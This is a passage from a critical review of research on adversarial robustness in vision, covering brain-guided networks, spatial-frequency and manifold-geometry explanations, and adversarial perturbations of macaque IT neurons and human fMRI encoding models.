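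$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used human brain scans in a method they called neural guidance, and compared seven areas along the visual pathway. The scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which volunteers viewed thousands of photographs in a high-resolution MRI scanner. The main analysis uses scans from one volunteer, who saw 9,841 different pictures. Because that is too few to train a robust classifier, the researchers first trained a ResNet-18 to predict the activity of one brain area from a picture. They then froze this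 predictor and used it to estimate brain responses to ImageNet pictures that the volunteer had never seen.

The guided network is another ResNet-18. Its shared layers turn picture $x_i$ into features $z_i$, which feed two outputs. A task head $f^t$ names the object, and a neural head $f^n$ estimates the brain response. With $y_i$ for the correct label and $g$ for the frozen predictor, training minimises

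$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(f^{t}(z_i),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\big\lVert f^{n}(z_i)-g(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the squared error in the brain response, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The researchers removed the neural head before attacking the network, so guidance could affect robustness only through the shared layers.

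Four control networks tested simpler explanations. One had no neural head. Another learned to imitate a predictor with random weights, to test whether any extra task would help. The other two learned to imitate the trained predictors for V1 and for TO, a temporal-occipital area late in the pathway, but each picture was paired with the brain response to a different picture. This kept the statistics of brain activity while removing its connection to the image.

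All the controls were about equally vulnerable to a PGD attack, and all seven guided networks were more robust. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, followed by V4, then by the lateral occipital area (LO) and two areas on the underside of the brain (VO and PHC). Guidance from TO helped most. The order was similar in three other volunteers, under four other attacks and in an image-captioning task. It also held on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, although the gains were smaller. Networks guided by later areas also had a stronger shape bias.

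Shao, Ma and colleagues compared guidance with weight decay, a standard method of keeping a network's weights small, but not with adversarial training. Guided networks resisted attacks transferred from an ordinary network better than weight-decay networks that were about equally smooth (their loss changed about as slowly with small changes to the image). This result is hard to interpret because a transferred attack may fail just because the two networks differ, so the direct attacks are better evidence.

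The order of the brain areas may not reflect only their place in the pathway. TO is better known for its response to motion than for object recognition. It also had the cleanest scanner signal and the most accurate predictor, as the researchers point out. Better data could have provided better guidance. A predictor trained on something meaningful that doesn't come from a brain, such as the similarity between object names, would be a useful further control. Without it, the study can't show that the information has to be neural.

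Brain responses may also be an imperfect source of robustness, because Guo and colleagues could easily alter the responses of macaque IT neurons. Brain guidance could still help an ordinary network, which starts out less robust than those neurons.

### The low-frequency explanation

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (Li, Caro and colleagues, 2023) offered a simple reason for these gains. Later visual areas prefer lower frequencies, so a network trained to imitate the brain could acquire the same preference and depend less on fine detail that an attacker can easily change. Shao, Ren and colleagues cite two of the paper's findings in support: brain-aligned networks relied more on low frequencies, and a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network made it more robust. If this is right, a network that acquires the same preference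 without brain data should become about as robust.

Li and colleagues got their best results with a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, this blur halves the contrast at about 28 cycles per image and reduces it to a quarter at 39.6, the centre of the human channel in the 2023 masking study. A benefit credited to low frequencies could therefore come from the part of the human channel that the blur lets through. Shao, Ren and colleagues set out to distinguish these two explanations.

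### What guidance does to the perturbation spectrum

They computed a perturbation spectrum for each of the seven guided networks and four controls from the earlier study, using successful PGD attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They then correlated the change in each frequency band's share of the power, relative to the unguided network, with the gain in robustness. Because the unguided network was the baseline, the correlations included the other ten networks.

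| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of the networks. With ten networks and no ties, a value of 0.98 means that the order by robustness and the order by power in the human channel differ by only two swaps of adjacent networks. The spectra were nearly the same when the researchers used other attack budgets, an L2 attack, or the fast gradient sign method, so the choice of attack doesn't explain the pattern.

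More robust networks had a smaller share of perturbation power between 7 and 14 cycles per image, well below the human channel, so the pattern is not a simple move from high frequencies to low ones. The researchers therefore caution against dividing the spectrum into just "low" and "high".

These correlations are less informative than they look. The shares for each network add up to 100%, so a rise in one band's share requires a fall in another's, and the four correlations aren't independent results. The ten networks also all used the same guidance method and data from one volunteer's brain, so they aren't independent cases either, like the networks in the adversarial series.

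The changes in the spectrum were also small. In every network, guided or not, perturbation power was low at the lowest frequencies and increased towards the high ones. Since a perturbation spectrum measures only sensitivity, the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the more robust networks recognised objects mainly from the human channel.

### Imposing the preference without brain data

To test for a causal effect, Shao, Ren and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, with five copies of each network. They replaced some of the training pictures with versions in which only the chosen frequency band kept its original phases. The weak treatment usually replaced 30% of the pictures, and the strong one 50%. They then attacked the networks on 2,500 unaltered pictures, with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and scored robustness as the area under the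 curve of accuracy against budget.

The researchers chose three low-frequency treatments. The first kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, where the guided networks had shown a change. The second used the profile of the 1.5-pixel blur from Li and colleagues. The third used a mixture of blur profiles from Jang and Tong's training method. The blurs only determined which phases to scramble.

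| Band with its original phases in the altered pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with the strong treatment |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Profile of a 1.5-pixel blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Mixture of blur profiles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in half of the altered pictures, below 3.5 in the other half | Lower |
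| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 | Lower than when only the human channel was scrambled |

Training on the human channel made the networks less robust, even though the perturbation spectra confirmed that it had increased the share of perturbation power in that channel, as intended. Robustness fell more under the strong treatment, which makes a chance result less likely.

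The mixed treatment, in which some pictures kept the human channel and others kept the lowest frequencies, produced a spectrum more like that of the guided networks but still reduced robustness. However, no single altered picture kept both bands intact. A network might benefit from learning how coarse and middle frequencies relate to each other, and this experiment did nothing extra to encourage that.

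The last two rows of the table test whether the networks need a particular frequency band to be robust. Scrambling the human channel did less harm than scrambling the lowest frequencies, so the human channel is not uniquely important for robustness. We can't tell from this comparison how much either band matters, because the networks could compensate with other bands and the two treatments may have destroyed different amounts of useful information. Scrambling a third band, such as 7 to 14 cycles per image, would have shown how much robustness a network loses when any part of the spectrum becomes unreliable.

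The robustness score also isn't divided by accuracy on clean pictures, unlike the score in the 2024 study of guidance. Training on pictures with most of their phases scrambled could make a network worse at recognising clean pictures, which alone would lower its accuracy under every attack. The score therefore can't separate greater vulnerability from poorer recognition. But the low-frequency treatments also scrambled much of each picture without reducing the score, so scrambling in general can't be the whole reason for the loss.

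### How much low frequencies can explain

Low-frequency training did help a little, so Shao, Ren and colleagues compared its effect with that of guidance. The guided networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the networks in the main experiment started from scratch. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used a recipe close to the one for guidance to repeat the two most successful low-frequency treatments: the strong treatment that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, and the strong mixture of blur profiles.

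The first of these shifted the spectrum towards low frequencies about twice as far as guidance had, but the networks were no more robust than any of the guided ones. The mixture shifted the spectrum up to four times as far and made the networks about as robust as the one guided by LO. That network had barely moved towards low frequencies, so it must have gained most of its robustness in some other way.

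This is good evidence that low frequencies are not the full explanation, although "modest" may understate their effect. In the 2024 study, guidance from LO worked better than guidance from V1, V2 or V4. If that order also held in the comparison, training on a suitable mixture of scrambled pictures could match guidance from several of the brain areas without using any brain data. The strong mixture altered 80% of the training pictures, judging by the probabilities in the methods, whereas the other strong treatments in the main experiment altered 50%. Some of its advantage might come from altering more pictures.

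The size of the benefit also depends on how experimenters impose the preference. An earlier report on the project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models* (2026), describes experiments with filtered pictures and with noise that suppressed particular bands. Neither the human channel nor low frequencies improved robustness in those experiments. Filtering also failed to improve robustness in the full study, where it shifted the networks' sensitivity less cleanly than scrambling did. The researchers suggest that scrambling discourages a network from relying on the unwanted frequencies, whereas merely removing them doesn't.

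The fixed filter used by Li and colleagues may work for a different reason. It stays in place during the attack, so every perturbation has to pass through it, and it removes most of the high-frequency part. A network that only saw altered pictures in training has no such filter when it is attacked. Shao, Ren and colleagues add that the filter changes the gradients used for both training and attack, which makes its effect hard to attribute to frequency preference. The two studies can both be right, because a permanent low-pass filter might offer some protection even though training a network to prefer low frequencies offers little.

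### What this means for the narrow-channel proposal

The 2023 proposal was to make networks robust by narrowing the band in which noise harms recognition. Shao, Ren and colleagues instead increased the networks' sensitivity in the human channel, and they measured the result with perturbation spectra rather than critical-band masking. Nobody knows whether the trained networks had narrower masking channels.

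Training might have narrowed these networks' channel in some situations. To classify a picture whose phases were scrambled outside the human channel, a network has to ignore misleading patterns at those frequencies, much as people do in a masking experiment. But at least half of its training pictures were intact, and it could use the whole spectrum for those. A masking test on the trained networks would show whether their channel had narrowed, with no further training needed.

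The researchers may also have chosen the wrong octave. They used the 2023 figure of 28 to 56 cycles per image, but the later analysis of the same human data put the centre near 19. If the later figure is right, the experiment trained networks on frequencies just above the human channel. The 1.5-pixel profile would have preserved about 70% of the original phase weighting at 19 cycles per image, but it also preserved all the lower frequencies. No treatment isolated the octave from 14 to 28 cycles per image.

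The published formula adds to the uncertainty. It centres the mask at $\log_2 f = 4.5$, with $f$ in cycles per image, which gives 22.6 cycles per image. In the 2023 study, 4.5 was the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, which gives 39.6 cycles per image. This may just be a notation error, since the rest of the paper consistently uses 28 to 56 cycles per image. But if the training program used the printed formula, its mask ran from about 16 to 32 cycles per image at half height, close to the later estimate of the human channel. The researchers have released their code, so others can check which formula it used.

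The paper also overstates the earlier evidence for the narrow-channel idea. It cites the 2023 study as finding that networks were more robust the more they concentrated on the human channel. But that study measured channel width, and the relationship between width and robustness reversed among adversarially trained networks. The new result is therefore less surprising than the paper's introduction suggests.

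The researchers trained only ResNet-18s and changed their frequency preference only through the training pictures. In the brain, individual neurons have their own frequency tuning, which anatomy may partly fix. A network with the same tuning built into its units might behave differently. Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested something close to this with their V1 filters, and there too the range of frequencies had little effect on robustness.

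### The geometry of representations

Shao, Ren and colleagues also tested whether training networks on particular frequencies made them arrange pictures more as the brain does, by comparing their representational geometry with that of V1, V4 and TO. Most of these networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary ones. Training on the strong mixture of blur profiles slightly increased similarity to V1 and V4, but far less than brain guidance did. The guided networks had an advantage in this test because they had learned from the same volunteer's responses in the same areas. Still, the comparison shows that a network can acquire a similar perturbation spectrum without arranging pictures similarly.

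The researchers propose that this arrangement makes guided networks robust. Their account relies on the idea of a manifold, the continuous surface formed by all the responses that a network or brain area gives to one object as it moves, turns or changes size. The responses to all pictures of a category form a category manifold. Two manifolds are linearly separable if a flat boundary can keep them apart. Recognition is easy when each manifold is compact and the gaps between manifolds are wide.

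A short calculation shows how this could protect a network. Suppose the response to an image lies at a distance $m$ from the boundary, and that changing the image by an L2 size of $\lVert\delta\rVert$ moves the response by at most $K\lVert\delta\rVert$. To change the answer, an attacker needs a perturbation of size

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{m}{K}$$

A network can thus become more robust by increasing the gap $m$ or by reducing $K$, the rate at which its responses change. Neither requires a particular frequency band. A preference for certain frequencies could still develop as a side effect, because patterns that stay stable when an object moves help keep the object's manifold compact, while fine texture often changes too much to do so.

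The calculation also shows why separability isn't enough for robustness. Any network that classifies clean pictures accurately has separated its categories to some extent, yet an ordinary one is easy to fool. An adversarial perturbation changes the image in a direction in which ordinary pictures rarely vary, so measurements on ordinary pictures may reveal little about $K$ in that direction.

In the 2025 revision of *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao, Ma and colleagues found that category manifolds become smaller and easier to separate along the human visual pathway. Guided networks acquired these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted how much robustness they gained. The researchers then trained networks to match only the brain's category manifolds, a method they call manifold guidance. Guidance from later areas again produced more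 robust networks.

Manifold guidance tests whether geometry is enough to produce the robustness, just as phase scrambling tests whether frequency preference is, and geometry did better. But the researchers claim only that manifold guidance reproduces the order of the gains "qualitatively", so it is unclear how much of the full benefit it provides. As with the original method, a brain area with well-separated categories may help simply because it provides information about which categories resemble each other, and that information could come from sources other than a brain.

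It is also unclear which geometric property matters. *Model manifold analysis suggests the human visual brain is less like an optimal classifier* (2025) compared 12 measures of manifold geometry in 117 networks. A signal-to-noise ratio previously linked to learning from a few examples best predicted similarity to the human visual cortex, outperforming manifold capacity, a measure of how many categories a flat boundary can separate. The study concerns similarity to the brain, not robustness, but it suggests that separability doesn't fully describe what makes the brain's arrangement distinctive.

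Another geometric measure, the eigenspectrum, is more closely related to $K$. Researchers record the responses of many units to many images and find the direction in which the responses vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. In the visual cortex, the variance along direction $n$ falls approximately as a power of $n$:

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

When the exponent $\alpha$ is small, much of the variance lies in the later directions, which tend to encode fine differences between images. Two nearly identical images can then produce quite different responses.

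Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues derived a limit for smooth responses in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). The reasoning can be sketched with waves, though these waves run across the space of possible images and are not gratings within a picture. If images vary in $d$ independent ways, the number of waves with a frequency up to $k$ grows as $k^d$, so wave number $n$ has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. Its contribution to the average squared rate of change is its variance times its squared frequency. The total is

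$$\sum_{n} n^{2/d}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This sum stays finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. Natural images vary in many ways, so $d$ is large and the limit is close to 1. In mouse V1, Stringer and colleagues measured an exponent just above 1, which means the responses carry about as much fine detail as they can while remaining smooth.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to networks in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. Macaque V1 had an exponent of at least 1, while the networks' exponents were lower. Robust networks had slightly higher exponents than ordinary ones, which brought them closer to V1. They also had units whose preferred frequencies were closer to V1's, and they predicted its responses better. Because both properties changed together, the study can't separate the geometric explanation from the frequency one.

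Making a network robust can also make it more brain-like. Kong and colleagues compared networks that already differed in robustness. In the data of Dapello, Marques and colleagues, adversarially trained networks explained V1 responses better than any other trained network, although their training used no brain data. A correlation between geometry and robustness is therefore open to the same objection as one between frequency and robustness.

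An exponent also describes only how variance is distributed across directions, not which images differ along them or whether an attacker can exploit the most sensitive directions. The limit applies to an average over images, whereas an attacker looks for the worst direction at one image. To test whether the exponent is a cause, researchers would need to change it directly during training while keeping the images' frequency content fixed, then measure robust accuracy, the perturbation spectrum and the masking channel in the same networks.

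## Adversarial attacks on neurons in the macaque brain

Training a network on brain recordings makes sense as a defence only if the brain resists adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks do. For a long time, this was mostly an assumption. Neuroscientists had tested IT neurons with large changes, such as scrambling pictures and moving or resizing objects. Guo and colleagues were the first to measure how these neurons respond to the tiny, targeted changes that fool networks. They needed targeted changes because random ones rarely come close to the worst case.

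### How to measure a neuron's sensitivity

An electrode in the brain picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Each electrode in this experiment recorded several neighbouring neurons at once, so the unit of measurement is a "site" rather than a single cell. A site's response is the number of spikes recorded there per second.

Adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in a site's response that a perturbation within the budget can produce, averaged over images and divided by the site's normal spread. With $r_i(x)$ for the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of its responses to many clean images,

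$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\big|\,r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\,\big|\Big]$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A site's responses to clean images have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations within some budget have these effects on three images:

| Image (invented data) | Clean response | Perturbed response | Size of change |
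|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| B | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The average change is 30 spikes per second, so the sensitivity at that budget is 30/40 = 0.75. Dividing by the spread cancels the units, so a site that fires spikes can be compared with a network unit that outputs an arbitrary number.

### Six days of attacks and retraining

Guo and colleagues computed their attacks on a model of the recorded sites, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a linear readout that gave one output for each of the 21 sites. They chose the size of the perturbations used in training (an L2 norm of 2) and the layer to read from by three criteria: how similarly the layer and IT arranged images, how well the layer predicted IT responses, and how strongly perturbations aimed at the layer affected IT neurons. Layer 4.0, in the last stage of the network, did best on all three.

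The monkey had two arrays of electrodes in the central and anterior parts of IT. A day of the experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took a new batch of ImageNet photographs. The first batch had 1,000, one from each category.
2. For each image and target site, they ran PGD on the model twice, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
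3. They showed the clean and perturbed images in random order while the monkey looked at the centre of the screen. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey.
4. They counted each site's spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.
5. They trained the whole model on the responses to both clean and perturbed images, and used the updated model the next day.

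They repeated this over six days. On the first day the readout had random weights, so the perturbations didn't target any real site. After that, each round corrected mistakes that the model's own attacks had exposed. This resembles adversarial training, except that the correct answers came from the monkey's neurons.

Between the second and sixth days, the available training data grew from about 20,000 to 100,000 samples, and the measured effect of perturbations with an L2 size of 1 grew 2.7-fold. Adding random noise or slightly blending the image with one from another category had a much smaller effect. Neurons can become less responsive to an image that was just shown, but this is unlikely to explain the results because a clean image and its perturbed version were shown 25 minutes apart on average.

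### Why the neural figure is a lower bound

An attack computed on a model can miss the worst perturbation, so it gives only a lower bound on a site's sensitivity. The model was imperfect and still improving, so a seventh day might well have produced larger changes.

The researchers also chose a cautious way to average. Spike counts vary from one showing to the next even when the image stays the same. If a perturbation had no effect at all, noise alone might still make the response differ by 10 spikes per second, sometimes up and sometimes down, and the average absolute change would be 10 rather than 0. To avoid this, they counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction that the previous day's model $f_i$ had predicted, and as negative otherwise:

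$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{sgn}\big(f_i(x_j+\delta_j)-f_i(x_j)\big)\,\big(r_i(x_j+\delta_j)-r_i(x_j)\big)$$

Noise now averages out to zero. When the model predicts the wrong direction for a real change, that change lowers the total, so the estimate can only overstate the neurons' robustness.

Guo and colleagues tested the networks much harder than the neurons. They attacked each unit with its own gradient, in both directions, and kept the best result from 100 random starts of 250 steps each. PGD can miss the worst perturbation in a network too, but a search this thorough probably came close to finding it.

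### How sensitive the neurons were

In a standard ResNet-50, small perturbations moved the responses of units in the last layer before the decision by more than ten times their normal spread, on average. The 21 IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, as one might expect if primate vision is robust.

However, the sites were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, both trained with an L2 budget of 3. The sensitivity measured at the sites is a lower bound, so stronger attacks could only widen this difference. The sites' tenfold advantage over the standard network is therefore an upper bound, and a better model of the sites might shrink it by allowing stronger attacks.

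Sensitivity increased with the budget at all 21 sites, so the average doesn't reflect just a few unusual ones. At three of the sites, the researchers also measured responses to 100 images separately, with ten repeats each, and most of these images had a nearby perturbation that changed the response. Vulnerable images are therefore common for neurons, as they are for networks.

Guo and colleagues tested whether people can see the smallest perturbations, which have an L2 size of 1. They showed 50 online participants two images in quick succession, each for 100 milliseconds, and asked whether the two were completely identical. For perturbations of this size, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were paying attention, because they scored 97.4% on occasional trials with two entirely different images.

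### Turning non-preferred images into preferred ones

Many IT neurons fire more for some kinds of object than for others, and vision scientists have long described neurons by these preferences. Guo and colleagues found the ImageNet categories that each site responded to most and least, then perturbed images from the least preferred categories to raise the site's response.

On average, a perturbation with an L2 size of 4.0 ± 1.6 was enough to raise the response to a non-preferred image to the level of preferred ones. At one example site, which responded weakly to dogs, a size of 2.5 was enough. The paper's discussion gives 2.5 for the recorded sites in general, but the average is 4.0. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of size 4 changes each colour value by about 2.6 of the 255 levels.

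Images with perturbations of size 10, or about 6.6 levels per value, drove 17 sites to 310 ± 60 spikes per second, compared with 216 ± 60 for clean images from the preferred categories. The perturbed images usually didn't look like anything from the preferred category. A perturbed image of a dog still looked like a dog, even though the site responded more strongly to it than to objects from its preferred category.

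The comparison uses the average response to a preferred category, so some individual photographs may produce a response above 216 at a site. The 51% detection rate applies to perturbations of size 1, not to those of size 4 or 10 that overturned category preferences. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a neuron's preferred category as a stable description of what the neuron detects.

### How fair the comparison with networks is

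The experiment used one monkey and 21 sites, a small basis for a claim about primate vision. Newer recordings from the same MIT laboratory make it less likely that this animal was unusual. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) attacked IT sites in three monkeys, usually about ten sites at a time. They wanted to raise the activity of chosen sites without disturbing the others. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs and fitted a model overnight, again based on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 2. The next day they showed the monkeys perturbed versions of new photographs.

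In one experiment, they targeted three of seven sites in turn, with 50 photographs for each:

| Target site | Range of responses to clean images, in spikes per second | Average response to perturbed images | Average increase, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

The first two sites fired more, on average, than they did for any of the clean images. The third stayed within its natural range. In each case the other sites changed little.

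The researchers also tried to move whole groups of sites in chosen proportions. On average, this shifted activity by 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.5 times the size of the side effects. In three of the four experiments, most of the combinations were those the model predicted would be easiest to move, so the average for a random combination is probably lower. The effects were smaller than the model predicted, as one would expect when the attack is computed on a model that only approximates the neurons.

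Gaziv and colleagues limited the predicted side effects of their perturbations, but not the size of the image change. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible on visual inspection, but without an L2 budget, their results can't be compared with the earlier sensitivity figures. The results confirm that small image changes can greatly alter the responses of IT neurons in several animals, but they don't show that IT is exactly as sensitive as a robust network.

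Recording several neurons per electrode does not necessarily change the measured sensitivity. If the neurons at a site all have the same preferences, adding up their responses multiplies the normal spread and the largest possible change by the same factor, so their ratio, the sensitivity, stays the same. In a linear approximation, this is also true of neurons with unrelated preferences. But if neighbouring neurons responded alike to ordinary photographs and were vulnerable to different perturbations, pooling would hide some sensitivity, and single neurons would be more fragile than the sites.

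Viewing time matters more. A spike count that stops 170 milliseconds after the image appears captures mainly the early response, so it would miss any later correction by signals from other areas. The early response is a reasonable counterpart to ResNet-50, which passes information in only one direction, but measuring it alone may make the whole visual system look more fragile than it is. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for 180 milliseconds in sequences that imitated natural eye movements and found effects of similar size, but they also stopped counting at 170 milliseconds.

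The choice of network layer is harder to defend. Guo and colleagues measured the networks at the last layer before the decision, because IT is thought to have a similar role. But in their own tests, the layer most similar to IT was 4.0, which comes earlier. IT and the robust networks differed only slightly in sensitivity, so their order could reverse if the networks were measured at layer 4.0, where sensitivity may well differ, or trained with a budget larger or smaller than 3.

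Dividing by the normal spread can also distort the comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one unit gives a response of 10 to 1% of images and 0 to the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1, so an attack that raises its response from 0 to 10 scores 10. A second unit has responses spread evenly between 0 and 10, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so the same change scores only 3.5. Both attacks cover the unit's whole natural range, but the usually silent unit looks almost three times as sensitive.

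If network units are silent for more images than IT sites are, this could explain part of the tenfold gap between the standard ResNet-50 and the brain. It would also make the robust networks look more sensitive than they are, which would strengthen the finding that they are at least as robust as IT. Expressing each change as a share of the unit's natural range would help settle the question.

The experiment also attacked one site at a time, whereas recognition draws on many neurons. Robust accuracy is a measure of a network's final answer, and the recordings have no equivalent. Perception could therefore be robust even if individual neurons are not, since later stages might average out the changes in their responses.

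The evidence supports the claim that individual IT sites and individual units in robust networks have comparable sensitivity. The paper's discussion makes the stronger claim that robust networks are already more robust than the brain, but this rests on a small difference that depends on the choice of layer and scale.

### Why attacks made for ordinary networks barely affect neurons

Earlier recordings had suggested that neurons were much harder to fool. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded from face patches, small regions of IT where most neurons respond strongly to faces. They altered pictures of human faces to evoke the responses that monkey faces usually evoke, and also tried to turn monkey faces and random noise patterns into human faces.

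Their perturbations were far larger than those of Guo and colleagues. Their formula gives L2 sizes from about 12 to 25, while Guo and colleagues give a range of 21 to 43 for the same perturbations. The two ranges are consistent because the pictures were grey, and counting three identical colour values per pixel instead of one multiplies the L2 size by $\sqrt{3}$.

Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using only the neurons' responses. It was right about 98% of the time on new, unaltered pictures. An attack counted as successful if the classifier classified the response to an altered human face as a response to a monkey face.

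One kind of attack blended the face with the most similar monkey face. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one category into another. A third computed adversarial perturbations on 14 ordinary networks at once, and a fourth computed them on a ResNet-101 with a readout fitted to 22 face-patch neurons.

At the largest budget, CycleGAN succeeded for 21% of human faces, the fitted model for 19% and blending for 10%. CycleGAN's result is less convincing than the fitted model's because its changes still succeeded for 16% of faces when the researchers added them upside down as a control. Much of its effect may therefore not have depended on putting monkey features in the right places. The upside-down versions of the other attacks succeeded for at most 4% of faces.

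Attacks made for the 14 ordinary networks had practically no effect on the neurons. Starting from noise patterns, these attacks succeeded for 0.6% of pictures, compared with an error rate of 0.4% on unaltered noise. Blending the noise with a human face succeeded for 87%. The network attacks were also largely ineffective on people.

Yuan and colleagues found that networks were more than 100 times easier to fool than primates, as measured by the mean squared change per pixel. This measure grows with the square of the L2 size. To turn half of the human faces into monkey faces, they needed a mean squared change of 2.1 for the networks and an estimated 1,030 for the neurons. That is a ratio of about 490, but only 22 in L2 size. They point out that the ratio is probably too high, because they could optimise attacks on networks directly.

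This doesn't contradict the later findings, since changing what a classifier reads from a whole group of neurons is harder than changing the firing at one site. The attacks on neurons were also weaker than their size suggests, because Yuan and colleagues fitted their model only once, to responses to clean pictures, and found that such models predicted responses to the altered pictures poorly. Guo and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network and retrained it on the neurons' responses to its own attacks.

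Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested how much the starting network matters. They fitted two models to face-patch sites in macaques, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained one. The two models predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower a site's firing in regular steps.

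If a model has captured what drives the site, the measured responses should follow these steps. For five sites in one monkey, the average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.86 with the robust model and 0.47 with the standard one. In a second monkey, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust model tended to alter the contours of faces, while the standard model altered local textures such as hair and fur.

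Five sites per animal is a very small sample, but the difference is large and appeared in both monkeys. This difference suggests that the network attacks in the earlier study failed largely because ordinary networks are sensitive to patterns that the neurons don't respond to. Their failure is therefore poor evidence that the neurons are robust, because an attack tests a neuron's robustness only as well as the model used to design it describes that neuron.

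### Frequencies and earlier visual areas

None of these experiments shows which spatial frequencies IT neurons are most vulnerable to. Guo and colleagues didn't analyse the spectrum of their perturbations, which would have reflected the model as well as the neurons. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks tend to be concentrated at low and middle frequencies, so an attack computed on one of these networks will favour those frequencies whatever the neuron's tuning. Yuan and colleagues discouraged fine patterns in the attacks they computed on networks and on their model of the neurons. A better test would confine perturbations of equal L2 size to one octave at a time and compare the changes in firing.

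The attacks also all targeted IT. Guo and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used networks to design images that drove V4 neurons, but with effectively no limit on how much an image could change. Kong and colleagues, who studied V1 without attacking any neurons, suggest that the visual system resists tiny perturbations partly by not encoding high spatial frequencies. If they are right, fine patterns should have little effect on V1 neurons, but coarser ones may still change their responses. Attacking V1, V4 and IT with the same limit on image changes would show whether sensitivity builds up along the pathway or is there from the start.

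### Attacks on models of human brain responses

Researchers can't place electrode arrays in healthy people, but they can attack models of human brain activity. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) did this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, using models that predict fMRI responses from a network's internal features. The features came from 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and the models predicted responses in three brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively.

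The ordinary models predicted brain responses about equally well, but they were very easy to attack. A perturbation with an L2 budget of 5, which a pilot experiment suggested people couldn't see, could push the predicted response to a face far outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The adversarially trained models were much more stable.

Sensitivity to attack also separated the models better than accuracy did. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, an earlier conference abstract by McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025), reports that the variance between models, on a normalised scale, was 0.025 for robustness and 0.002 for prediction accuracy. The larger variance is useful when dozens of models have nearly the same accuracy. But a measure such as the number of layers can also separate models without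 showing which is most like the brain.

Testing whether the models are vulnerable to the same perturbations is more informative. If two models both capture what drives a brain area, an image change that strongly affects one should affect the other. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that perturbations made for one ordinary model had little effect on the rest. For each model, they also computed the set of image changes to which 50 fMRI measurements were most sensitive. The most effective changes for two ordinary models were almost at right angles, as two random directions would be. At least some of these models must therefore incorrectly predict which small changes strongly affect the brain.

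Perturbations made for the robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models. This evidence is limited because the robust models were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, whereas the ordinary models had many different designs. When the researchers allowed larger perturbations, the ones made for robust models also became meaningful to a human viewer. For example, an attack on the model of the face area made a picture look either more or less like a face.

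McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that brain responses are stable under changes people can't see, so they treat the fragility of ordinary models as a clear departure from the brain. The recordings from IT make that assumption doubtful, since some sites changed their firing in response to perturbations that people could barely detect. An fMRI measurement averages over many neurons and may be more stable than a single site, but nobody showed these perturbations to people in a scanner. A good model should be about as sensitive as the brain area it describes, so one with almost no sensitivity could be as wrong as a fragile one.

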